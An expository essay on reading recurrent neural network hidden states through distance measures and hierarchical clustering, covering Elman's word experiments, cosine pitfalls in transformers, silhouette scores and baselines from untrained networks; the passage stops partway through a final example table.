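# Reading the hidden states of recurrent networks as a similarity space

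## Recurrent networks, hidden states and the distance between them

A recurrent neural network is a program that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each item to the next. Like other neural networks, it consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. The numbers it carries forward are the activations of its hidden units, which lie between input and output. These activations result from training rather than from anyone's choice, and they are almost unreadable when printed out.

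Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to interpret the hidden states of recurrent networks geometrically. A network with 150 hidden units has 150 activations after each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 150-dimensional space. If the points for "boy" and "girl" lie close together and the point for "chase" lies far from both, one might conclude that the network processes "boy" and "girl" similarly. Linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists have used this principle to map trained networks. They disagree about how much the maps explain, because some of the structure exists before training and some of it doesn't affect what the network does. The answer depends on what a hidden state is and how one measures the distance between two of them.

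### The update and the readout

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define a recurrent network by its update rule:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t-1} is the state from the previous step, and F is a nonlinear function that the weights determine. Given a starting state h_0 and a stream of inputs, the rule produces h_1, h_2 and so on. Each h_t is a hidden state, the vector of the hidden units' activations after input x_t. A further set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into the output. In these networks the readout is linear, y_t = W h_t + b. Earlier inputs can affect the output at step t only through h_{t-1}, which is the reason for studying the hidden states.

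Many of the early maps show a simple recurrent network (SRN), the design that Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced. An earlier network by Michael Jordan had fed its previous output back into itself. Elman fed back the hidden activations instead. Beside the input units sit context units, one for each hidden unit. After every step a connection with a fixed weight of 1.0 copies each hidden activation into its context unit, and at the next step the context units feed all the hidden units through trainable weights. Written as an update, this is

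h_t = σ(U x_t + V h_{t-1} + c)

where σ squashes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes U, V, c and the readout, and leaves the copying connections alone.

Two common designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates. These are units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state to control how much of the old state stays and how much new information enters. The LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state, so anyone who maps an LSTM has to say which vector the map shows.

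### Prediction, tokens and distributed patterns

Elman trained his networks to predict the next item in a sequence. The item that then arrives serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. One of his sequences was a stream of bits in groups of three, where the first two were random and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Only every third bit was predictable. After 600 passes through a stream of 3,000 bits, the network's error dropped at just those bits. To predict them, the network needed information about the previous bit as well as the current one.

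Another stream put the consonants b, d and g in random order and followed each b with one a, each d with two i's and each g with three u's. After the first u the network should predict another u, and after the third it should predict a consonant. The input is u both times, so the network can make both predictions correctly only if its hidden states differ.

A token is one occurrence of an input in its context, and a type is the input in general. Each hidden state corresponds to a token. To get a single point for a type, researchers usually average the hidden states of its tokens, which is convenient but loses whatever the context contributed. Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a subtler danger. Words of one category tend to follow similar words, and the hidden state depends heavily on what came before, so the averages for two such words can be close even in a network that has learned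 nothing. He advised checking the averages against the individual tokens.

A network cannot predict the next word of a sentence exactly, so the best it can do is output a probability for each possible next word. Words with the same likely successors therefore call for the same output, which is a reason to expect "boy" and "girl" to produce similar hidden states, though it does not guarantee it. In Elman's sentence simulation, each word was a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so any two words were exactly √2 apart. Unequal distances among the hidden states therefore cannot come from the input codes and must come from the order of the words or from the weights.

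Hidden states are usually distributed representations. In a localist scheme, each unit stands for one concept, so three units can represent three concepts. In a distributed scheme, each concept corresponds to a pattern across all the units, and every unit takes part in many patterns, so three on-off units can represent eight concepts. With graded activations there is no limit in principle, but Elman lists several in practice, including numerical precision and the decay of old information as the network repeatedly applies its update. A drawback of distributed representations is that a single unit's activation may mean nothing on its own. Distances avoid this problem because they use all the units at once. Rotating the axes of the space, for example, would change the coordinates but leave every Euclidean distance the same.

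### From a list of states to a similarity space

To compare hidden states, one freezes the weights so that the network stops learning, runs the inputs through it, saves the hidden vector after each input, and computes the distance between every pair of vectors. Elman saved about 27,000 vectors of 150 numbers each in this way to see whether words fell into classes. That many vectors have about 365 million pairwise distances. Averaging the vectors for each of his 29 words reduces this to 406, which helps to explain why averaging is appealing.

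The space with one axis per hidden unit is the state space. Read through a distance measure, so that near points count as alike for the network, it becomes a similarity space. The table of all the distances is a dissimilarity matrix. A toy network with two hidden units is enough to show one. Suppose that it gives these (invented) states for four words: boy (0.9, 0.2), girl (0.8, 0.3), chase (0.1, 0.9) and see (0.2, 0.7). The straight-line distances are:

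| | boy | girl | chase | see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| girl | 0.14 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| chase | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.22 |
| see | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0 |

The nouns are close to each other, the verbs are close to each other, and every noun is far from every verb.

The main reason to think the distance between states matters to the network is that the readout is smooth. With a linear readout, the outputs of two states can differ by at most s times the distance between the states, where s is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. For example, an output unit that reads the toy states with weights (1, −1) gives 0.7 for boy, 0.5 for girl, −0.5 for see and −0.8 for chase. Its s is √2, so boy and girl, which are 0.14 apart, can differ in output by at most 0.2, and they do differ by that much. Close states therefore give similar outputs unless the weights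 are very large. States that are far apart can also give similar outputs, because W can map the difference between them to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the update. Two close states that receive the same next input move to states that are also close, up to another stretching factor. These factors multiply over many steps, so two states that are close and give nearly the same output now can still lead to different behaviour ten inputs later.

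### Euclidean distance, cosine and correlation

The distances in the table are Euclidean. For two states u and v,

d(u, v) = √( Σ (u_i − v_i)² )

where the sum runs over the hidden units. Only the differences count. A step from 0.1 to 0.2 weighs as much as a step from 0.8 to 0.9, and a step on one unit weighs as much as an equal step on any other, whether or not the readout makes anything of it.

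The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, seen from the origin, is

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It ignores length altogether. Correlation goes one step further. It subtracts from each vector the mean of its own activations and then takes the cosine, so it also ignores any constant added to all the units of a state:

r(u, v) = cos(u − ū, v − v̄)

A state's nearest neighbour can depend on which of these measures we use. Let a = (0.2, 0.2), b = (0.8, 0.8) and c = (0.2, 0.4). By Euclidean distance, the nearest state to a is c, at 0.20, while b is at 0.85. By cosine, it is b, at 1, while c is at 0.95. Correlation is undefined for a and b, because subtracting each state's mean leaves only zeros. With two units, correlation can only be 1 or −1 where it is defined, but with three it can also take values in between. The three-unit states (0.1, 0.2, 0.3)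 and (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) have a correlation of 1, a cosine of 0.96 and a Euclidean distance of 0.87.

Euclidean distance and cosine happen to rank all six pairs of the four toy words in the same order, so the choice between them may not matter in a tidy case. When it does matter, it depends on whether a vector's length carries meaning. Elman used cosine to compare his network's outputs with the true probabilities of the next word, because the network might learn the proportions before it learned the exact sizes, so it made sense to ignore length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives the opposite case, where a vector's magnitude encodes confidence and discarding it may be undesirable.

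Another problem with using the cosine to compare hidden states is that it depends on where the origin is. The units of an SRN take values from 0 to 1, so the origin is a corner of the space and no two states can make an angle of more than 90 degrees. Subtracting the average of the four toy words from each of them lowers the cosine between boy and chase from 0.32 to nearly −1, but leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged.

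### Cosine and oversized dimensions in language models

Most recent work on these measures concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer has no recurrent update, but it gives each token a vector of activations at every layer, and people compare those vectors with the same formulas.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argued from an even simpler model, a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Dividing one coordinate of every item vector by ten and multiplying the same coordinate of every user vector by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosine between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of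 0. Dividing their second coordinates by ten moves them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which raises their cosine to 0.98. One common training objective favours neither scaling, so the cosine between items is arbitrary, while another avoids the problem because it has a unique scaling. Steck and his co-authors expect deep networks to have similar trouble, but their proof covers only linear models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training holds every vector to length one, the rescaling is no longer possible. One minus the cosine then equals exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures pick the same neighbours. This is a good defence of cosine for systems trained to use it, but it helps little with a finished recurrent network, because ordinary recurrent training imposes no such constraint.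 Bouhsine himself counts normalisation after training among the problematic cases.

How much the problem affects recurrent networks depends on the type of unit. A rectified linear unit outputs its summed input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling all its incoming weights and its bias while halving all its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour identical but changes the distances between hidden states, both Euclidean and cosine. The squashing units of an SRN can't be rescaled exactly in this way because their range is fixed. This makes their scale less arbitrary, though I would not call it meaningful for that reason.

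A second difficulty arises when a few dimensions are much larger than the rest. If the toy words had a third unit with activations of 50 for boy, 10 for girl, 48 for chase and 12 for see, all the cosines would exceed 0.99, and the nearest word to boy would be chase by either measure. The first two units would still separate nouns from verbs as well as before, but they would no longer determine which word is nearest.

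Something similar happens in real models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine in four transformers of that period. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 supplied more than 99 per cent of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed one dimension from the next-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so the removal largely changed which pairs looked alike. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero hardly altered the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. To correct for this dominance, they standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. In the toy example, the same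 step makes boy closer to girl (2.15) than to chase (3.33) again.

Dimensions with unusually large values can matter to a model's predictions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight newer models and zeroed the few dimensions that had extreme values on most inputs. In pythia-12b, zeroing these 36 of the 5,120 dimensions reduced the share of next words predicted correctly from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference. The large dimensions mostly pushed the model towards common words such as "the". In two of the eight models, opt-13b and gemma-9b, removing them had almost no effect. So one has to test whether a dimension that dominates the distances also matters to the model's predictions.

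Activation sizes vary a great deal between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and of only 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some extreme values, called massive activations, appear only at particular tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive and trace their onset to a single input channel. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vector of an affected token points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Such tokens would lie close together on a map, and their closeness would reveal very little about the text's content.

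*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the broadest comparison of measures so far. It tested nineteen measures against human labels for pairs of sentences, using nineteen models that turn text into vectors. Where the variance was spread over many dimensions, no alternative beat the cosine by a useful margin. Where a few directions dominated, a measure that compares only the rank order of the activations did better than the cosine, by about 0.05 in correlation with the labels. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one coordinate held 41 per cent of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Removing the ten strongest directions from the models with uneven variance erased most of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions did not. In the models with evenly spread variance, removing the strongest directions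 made the cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information. As similarity measures, cosine and correlation gave practically the same ranking throughout.

Parupudi suggests checking what share of the total variance the largest dimension holds, and treats anything above 1 per cent as a warning. That threshold is too low for small recurrent networks, because with 64 hidden units even a perfectly even spread gives each unit 1.6 per cent. The check is still useful because, although an SRN's units stop at 1 and cannot reach an activation of 8,000, a few of them can still hold most of the variance. If two states differ by 0.5 on five units and by 0.02 on the other 145, those five account for 96 per cent of the squared distance. Standardising the units would even this out, but it would also give units that barely vary the same weight as units that vary across their whole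 range.

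## Grouping hidden states into trees

Elman's 29 words have 406 distances between them, too many for most people to pick out groups by eye. Hierarchical clustering sorts the hidden states into groups, and those groups into larger groups, using only the distances. The result is a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups that meet there.

### How the groups form

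The usual method is agglomerative, meaning that it builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Put every state in a group of its own.
2. Join the two groups that are closest to each other.
3. Work out the distance from the new group to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one group is left.

In the toy table, boy and girl are the closest pair, so they join first, at a distance of 0.14. Chase and see join next, at 0.22, which leaves two groups of two words. The table has four distances between words in different groups: 1.06, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.72. A rule called the linkage combines these into a single distance between the groups.

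| Linkage | Distance between two groups | Height of the last join |
|---|---|---|
| Single | the smallest distance between their members | 0.72 |
| Complete | the largest distance between their members | 1.06 |
| Average | the mean of all the distances between their members | 0.89 |

Here the linkage changes only the height of the last join, but in other cases it changes which groups form. Suppose a single hidden unit has activations of 0.10, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.43 for four inputs. Every linkage joins the first two at a distance of 0.10. Single linkage then adds the third at 0.11 and the fourth at 0.12, which gives the tree a staircase shape. Complete linkage uses the distance to the farthest member of a group, which puts the third input 0.21 from the first pair. It therefore joins the third to the fourth at 0.12, then joins the two pairs at 0.33. Average linkage finds the same two pairs and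 joins them at 0.22. Whether these data appear to contain two clusters therefore depends partly on the choice of linkage.

In a dendrogram, the distance between two words is the height of the join where their branches meet. With average linkage, the tree for the toy example puts every noun 0.89 from every verb, although the true distances range from 0.72 to 1.06. A tree with 29 leaves has 28 joins, so 28 heights replace 406 pairwise distances. The order of the leaves means very little, because swapping the two branches at any join leaves the tree the same. In Elman's dendrogram, for example, "eat" is next to "mouse", but their branches meet only at the very top.

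### NETtalk

Clustering came to recurrent networks from feedforward networks, which keep no state from one step to the next. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg described NETtalk, a feedforward network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It takes a window of letters, seven in the standard version, and outputs the sound of the middle one. They averaged the activations of its 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and clustered the averages by Euclidean distance with complete linkage. The top split of the resulting tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights, but clustering their activations gave nearly the same tree.

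*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* reports that the vowels in NETtalk's hidden layer appeared to be arranged by where in the mouth a speaker forms them, although the coding of the sounds contained no such features. Further work showed that most of this arrangement was already present in the simple correspondences between vowel sounds and their spellings. A tree can therefore reveal a regularity that the network simply copied from the data.

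### Elman's word experiment

Elman wanted to know whether a network could find classes of words from word order alone. He wrote a program that generated two- and three-word sentences from templates. One template combined a human noun, the verb "eat" and a food, as in "woman eat sandwich". Another combined an aggressive creature, "eat" and a human, as in "dragon eat man". (Elman gives 13 word classes and 15 templates in his text, but 12 and 16 in his tables.) The program produced 10,000 sentences from a vocabulary of 18 nouns and 11 verbs. Elman joined them into a stream of 27,354 words with no mark between sentences, though he also gives the total as 27,454. He represented each word as a vector with a single 1 in one of 31 positions, two of which no word used.

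The network, an SRN with 150 hidden units, passed through the stream six times. At the end, its root-mean-square error against the actual next word was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network that switches off all its outputs. Even a perfect predictor would still make errors on this measure, because the preceding words do not determine which food the woman will eat. Elman therefore worked out the true probabilities by collecting, for every word in the stream, the sentences that were identical up to that point and counting what followed. Measured against these probabilities, the error was 0.053 and the mean cosine was 0.916.

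So the network had learned a good deal about the order of the words. It is harder to tell how much of the 0.916 depended on its memory, because Elman gives no figure for a predictor that uses only the current word. Some predictions need memory, because only food can follow "woman eat", while a person or an animal can also follow "dragon eat".

Elman then clustered the average hidden states of the 29 words. He does not state which linkage he used. The top split in the tree separates verbs from nouns. The verbs include groups that always take an object, such as "chase", never take one, such as "sleep", or sometimes take one, such as "move". The nouns divide into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns are split into humans (woman, girl, man, boy) and animals, and the animals into large (monster, lion, dragon) and small (mouse, cat, dog). The inanimate nouns form three groups: breakable things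 (plate, glass), foods (sandwich, cookie, bread) and a group of car, book and rock.

This structure came from the templates rather than the input vectors, and the tree largely recovers the classes from which the program built its sentences. Elman supplied the labels. Nothing in the training data concerned size, and the words he labelled "large animals" are ones that occur in similar positions, before verbs such as "smash". He stressed that the network had no access to what the words refer to, and quoted Jay McClelland's remark that the task is like learning a language by listening to the radio.

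Elman also tested the trained network with a word it had never received. He gave "zog" a new input pattern, generated another 10,000 sentences in which "zog" replaced "man", and ran them through the network once without further training. In the new tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had held, among "woman", "girl" and "boy". He compared this to how a person guesses the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence.

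### Plate's objection to averaging

Tony Plate's warning that averages can group words by category even without learning, which Elman printed in a footnote, applies directly to this tree. The update rule of an SRN shows how this can happen. If we ignore the squashing function, the average state of a word w is

h̄_w = U x_w + V m_w + c

where m_w is the average of the states that come just before w. Since x_w contains a single 1, U x_w is simply one column of U. In an untrained network these columns are random, so on their own they would place all the words at roughly equal distances. The term V m_w is different. "Boy" and "girl" follow the same words equally often, so their m_w are nearly equal, while "chase" follows only nouns and has a different m_w. If these differences are larger than the chance variation among the columns of U, clustering will sort the words into classes although training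 has not changed a single weight.

Averaging makes the effect stronger. The hidden state for a single occurrence of "boy" is influenced by the particular state before it. The average over all occurrences keeps only what those preceding states have in common, which depends on the word's class.

The zog test is open to the same objection. Training adjusts the weights from an input unit only when that unit is active. If "zog" used one of the two spare positions, its column of U still had its random starting values, so only V m_w could place "zog" near "boy". Because "zog" occurred exactly where "man" would have, its m_w matched that of "man". The result supports Elman's point that context alone was enough to put a new word among the human nouns, but it does not show that the network had to learn anything for this to happen.

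### The clustering of all the tokens

Elman also clustered all roughly 27,000 states to check the averages against the individual tokens. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part would be identical to the tree of averages, with each word's branch dividing into its tokens. No token appeared in another word's branch.

This shows that the 29 words are separate groups of states and that averaging did not create the groups. Whether learning created them is still open. Every token of "boy" receives the same column of U, whatever the context, so the tokens of a word have something in common in any SRN. If that column is large compared with the contribution of the context, an untrained network will also keep the tokens of each word together.

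The agreement between the upper parts of the two trees is weaker evidence than it seems. For any two words, with tokens a and b,

mean ‖a − b‖² = ‖ā − b̄‖² + s_a² + s_b²

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two words and s_a² and s_b² measure how widely their tokens spread around them. Suppose that the tokens of each word have already joined into one group, and that the linkage averages the squared distances. From there on, the joins depend on the distances between the word averages, with an allowance for spread. These are the same averages that Plate distrusted, so whatever produced noun and verb branches in the first tree will tend to produce them in the second. Other linkages weaken this argument, but Elman's is unknown. The direct test would have been to cluster the states of a network with random weights. He reports no such control, and clusters do occur in untrained networks.

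Elman also printed the subtrees for some tokens of "boy" and "girl", which showed a finer structure. With some exceptions, the tokens of "boy" at the start of a sentence formed one group and those at the end formed another, and the sentence-final tokens were grouped further by the words before them. The subtree for "girl" was arranged similarly. Elman concluded that two tokens of John have the same spatial relation to each other as the corresponding tokens of Mary. He saw this as a way for a network to represent a type and its tokens together, without the explicit index that a symbolic program would attach to each occurrence.

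Part of this parallel comes from the update rule. Replacing "boy" with "girl" in any context adds the same vector to the state before squashing, the difference between two columns of U. For the same set of contexts, the tokens of "girl" are then an exact copy of the tokens of "boy", shifted by that vector. Squashing distorts the copy, but the subtrees should still resemble each other somewhat with almost any weights. A dendrogram also can't confirm the claim about spatial relations, because it records the distance between two tokens but not the direction.

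### What the method adds

Clustering produces a tree from any set of states. If 29 states of 150 activations are generated by drawing each activation at random between 0 and 1, the distances between them will average about 5.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. No state has a meaningful neighbour, but the algorithm still makes 28 joins, and with suitable labels a reader could probably find an explanation for a few of them. The join heights show that the groups aren't real, because with average linkage they all fall in a narrow band around 5. A tree with real groups has low joins within them and much higher joins between them.

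The hidden states of a trained network can be almost equally far apart. Bullinaria's 1994 paper *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* analysed a feedforward network with 300 hidden units that had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words without error. He averaged its hidden states for each of 65 letter-to-sound mappings. The distances between these averages had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The tree looked reasonable, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups, but Bullinaria concluded that distances this similar made clustering of little use.

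Bullinaria also found some words misplaced in the tree. Irregular words were grouped with words that have similar spelling but a different vowel, such as "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Words in which "ind" has a long vowel, such as "grind", were in the wrong high-level group. The network still pronounced all of these words correctly. He argues that this is possible because the network does not use Euclidean distance. Its output weights pick out particular directions in the hidden space, so two states can be close overall but differ along the one direction that determines the vowel.

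The clustering method also produces a hierarchy whether or not the states have one. Elman took the tree as a sign that the network's categories were hierarchical, although he called the hierarchy soft and implicit, with large regions of the space for broad classes and smaller regions inside them for narrow ones. But suppose that changing the word from "boy" to "girl" moves the state by 1.0 in one direction, and changing its position from first to last moves it by 0.9 at right angles to that. The four states form a rectangle. Its shortest sides connect tokens of the same word, so the tree splits first by word and then by position. If the effect of position grows to 1.1, the tree splits first by position and then by word. In both cases, word and position affect the state independently, and neither distinction is a subdivision of the other.

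A tree also gives each item one place, but Elman's categories overlap. "Break" and "see" are each examples of two verb classes, yet each appears on only one branch. A reader can't tell from the tree whether a word belongs firmly to its group or was nearly as close to another.

Finally, a dendrogram discards the order of the states in time. Shuffling the saved states before clustering would give the same tree, apart from how ties are broken. Elman noted this and described the states in his trees as snapshots. The trees show that the state after "boy" differs from the state after "chase", but not how the network gets from one to the other.

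### The silhouette score

To check whether groups are really separate, one can cut the tree at some height, which leaves a flat set of groups, and compare distances within and between them. (Some researchers go on to treat such groups as the states of a simple machine.) The silhouette score does this for each state i:

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from i to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance from i to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the state lies well inside its group, a score near 0 means it lies on a border, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. For "boy" in the toy example, a is 0.14 and b is the mean of 1.06 and 0.86, or 0.96, so the score is 0.85. The mean score over all four words is 0.79. Grouping "boy" with "chase" and "girl" with "see" instead would give a mean of −0.38.

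Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, used the score on networks that classify spoken requests. Their first dataset, SNIPS, contains requests with seven purposes, or intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The network reads a request word by word and names the intent from its last hidden state. They grouped the states with K-means instead of building a tree. K-means takes a fixed number of groups, assigns each state to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

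For a GRU with 16 hidden units and seven groups, the mean silhouette was about 0.52 over the states after every word (a figure in the paper gives 0.57) and 0.79 over the final states alone. The difference makes sense, since the intent is often still unclear after the first word or two. LSTMs and plain recurrent networks gave similar values. The groups of final states were also compact. In the 16-unit GRU, their members lay on average 0.75 from the group's centre, while the centres lay on average 4.75 from the starting state.

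A silhouette score above 0.5, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues treat as a sign of high-quality clusters, is too generous a threshold on its own. Points spread evenly along a line have no groups, but cutting the line in the middle gives two halves with a mean silhouette of about 0.63. K-means looks for cuts that keep groups compact, so it tends to raise the score used to evaluate it. The 0.52 for all states is therefore weak evidence of separate regions. The 0.79 for the final states is more convincing, particularly because each of the seven centres lined up with the readout weights of a different intent, with cosines above 0.9. A comparison with an untrained network would have strengthened this evidence further.

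Their second dataset, ATIS, consists of questions about air travel, almost three quarters of which have the same intent. Many of the rare intents merged into one dense region, where K-means would have found misleading groups. They therefore grouped the final states by their true intents and computed the silhouette of each group. They also measured the readout alignment, the cosine between the centre of an intent's states and that intent's readout weights. The last column below gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the network finds most examples of an intent and rarely applies its label wrongly.

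| Intent | Test sentences | Silhouette | Readout alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| flight number | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| aircraft | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Questions about flight numbers formed nearly as distinct a group as questions about flights, but the network recognised only two of the eight. Questions about aircraft were on average closer to another group than to their own, yet the network recognised six of the nine. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain both cases by the direction of the readout weights, which can miss a distinct group or pick out states that are mixed with others.

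The numbers are small, and one of the study's other examples doesn't support the argument. The study counts the intent "flight time", which has a silhouette of 0.00 and a perfect F1 score, among those that succeed despite poor separation. But the test set contains only one "flight time" sentence, and a group with a single member has a silhouette of 0 by convention.

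## How much structure is there before training

*Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1989) clusters the states of an untrained network, which Elman did not do. The network read strings of letters, and with random weights its states already formed one group for each letter, subdivided by the letters that had come before. This structure arises from how the update changes the distance between two states.

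### How shared inputs bring states together

Suppose that whenever two states receive the same input, the update shrinks the distance between them by at least a factor c, where c is less than 1:

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ c ‖h − h′‖

An update is called a contraction if, whenever two states receive the same input, it multiplies the distance between them by at most some c < 1. If two sequences start differently but end with the same k inputs, their final states are then at most c^k times as far apart as they were before those inputs. With c = 0.5 and k = 5, that factor is 1/32. Two states of an SRN with 150 hidden units can be at most √150, or about 12.2, apart, so five shared inputs would bring them within 0.38 of each other. States with random activations, by comparison, are about 5 apart.

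Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a very simple update of this kind. With a single unit and inputs of 0 or 1, it can be written as

h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t

The state lies in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1 if the latest input is 1, and in the lower half if the latest input is 0. The input before that determines which quarter the state lies in, the one before that determines which eighth, and so on. A tree of these states would tend to split first by the latest input and then by the one before it, even though the update has no trained weights. This arrangement is called Markovian, after Markov models, which predict the next item from the last few.

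Whether an SRN is a contraction depends on its weights. The squashing function has a slope of at most 1/4, so c is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which V stretches any vector. For 16 hidden units and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, that factor is typically about 2.3, so c is at most about 0.58. For 150 units it is about 7, and the bound no longer guarantees a contraction. The states may still move closer together, because few differences lie along the direction that V stretches most and few units operate where the slope is steepest.

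State-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, have updates that are linear in the state, so the same argument applies to their first layer. Designers often initialise c close to 1 to give the model a long memory. When c is 0.99, 95 per cent of the distance between two states remains after five shared inputs, and halving the distance takes 69.

Contraction explains why states with the same recent inputs are close together, but not why states with different recent inputs are apart. Those states separate only if the inputs push them in sufficiently different directions. With small random weights, inputs don't move the state far, and the heights in the untrained tree of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues reached only about 0.6. However, the plotting program stretched every tree to fit the page, so a reader who ignores the scale could mistake small differences for large ones.

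### Kolen's random networks

In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) used contraction to argue against clustering the states of recurrent networks at all. His example was the Reber grammar, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had also used. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled T, P, S, X or V, and the labels along a path from the start to the end spell a string such as TXS or PTVV. To predict the next letter, a network must keep track of which node the string has reached.

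Kolen gave a two-unit SRN random weights and ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through it. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters of the string. With his printed weights, c is at most 0.27, so two shared letters reduce the distance between two states to at most 7.5 per cent of its earlier value. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters also determine which node the string has reached, so the network separated the nodes without any training.

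He found similar clumps in a second type of network, in which each input has its own version of V. He concluded that these clumps, the most cited discovery of recurrent network training, did not depend on training. He argued that training mostly changes the readout, since one can always construct an output function that gives each clump of a random network the right label. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) raised a related objection to extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

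The demonstration shows that clusters in the hidden states don't prove that the network learned them. But it covers only very small networks and a grammar that needs just two letters of memory. The output function Kolen has in mind may also need to give scattered clusters the same label, which an SRN's single layer of output weights can't always do. He acknowledges that the prediction task requires the network to arrange its clusters to suit this layer. Training can therefore teach the network how to arrange clusters that already existed.

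### How well untrained states predict

Grouping by recent inputs is useful for prediction because sequences with the same ending often continue in the same way. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured this benefit in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They ran a training sequence through an untrained SRN with 16 hidden units and used K-means to divide its states into at most 300 regions. For each region, they counted which symbols came next and used the proportions as predictions. The hidden weights stayed random, and only these counts came from the data.

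They tested this on two sequences of four symbols. One recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, with 8,000 symbols for training and 2,000 for testing. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, where the second half repeats the first in reverse order, with 3 in place of 1 and 4 in place of 2. Some of these strings were 20 symbols long, so a fixed short memory is not enough. For comparison, they fitted variable-length Markov models, which look further back only where doing so changes the prediction. In the table, a model that gives all four symbols equal probability would score 1, and lower is better. The network scores are averages over ten runs.

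| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model (best) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Untrained network with counts | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network with its own readout | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Trained network with counts | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained states accounted for 0.83 of the trained network's 0.86 improvement over equal probabilities. Nearly everything useful for this task was there before training, even though a map of the trained states might look impressive. On the nested strings, a third of the improvement came from training, and the trained network got fairly close to the best possible score of 0.477. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every trained network with both a Markov model and the predictions from its own untrained states.

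Untrained networks can also have elaborately structured hidden states. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) reports that these states form fractal clusters, and that the entropy, or unpredictability, of the input source limits the clusters' dimension. Intricate structure may therefore reflect unpredictable input rather than anything the network learned.

Random starting weights can also influence the result of training. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* proves that, as the number of hidden units grows, a linear recurrent network trained from random weights becomes equivalent to a certain weighted convolution, a filter that slides along the input. The paper uses this to explain why such networks handle long-term memory poorly.

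### A tree without a network

An untrained network is one baseline. Another is the training data itself. Suppose that a small corpus gives these (invented) proportions for the word that follows each of the four toy words:

| Word | next: boy | next: girl | next: chase | next: see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| girl | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| chase | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
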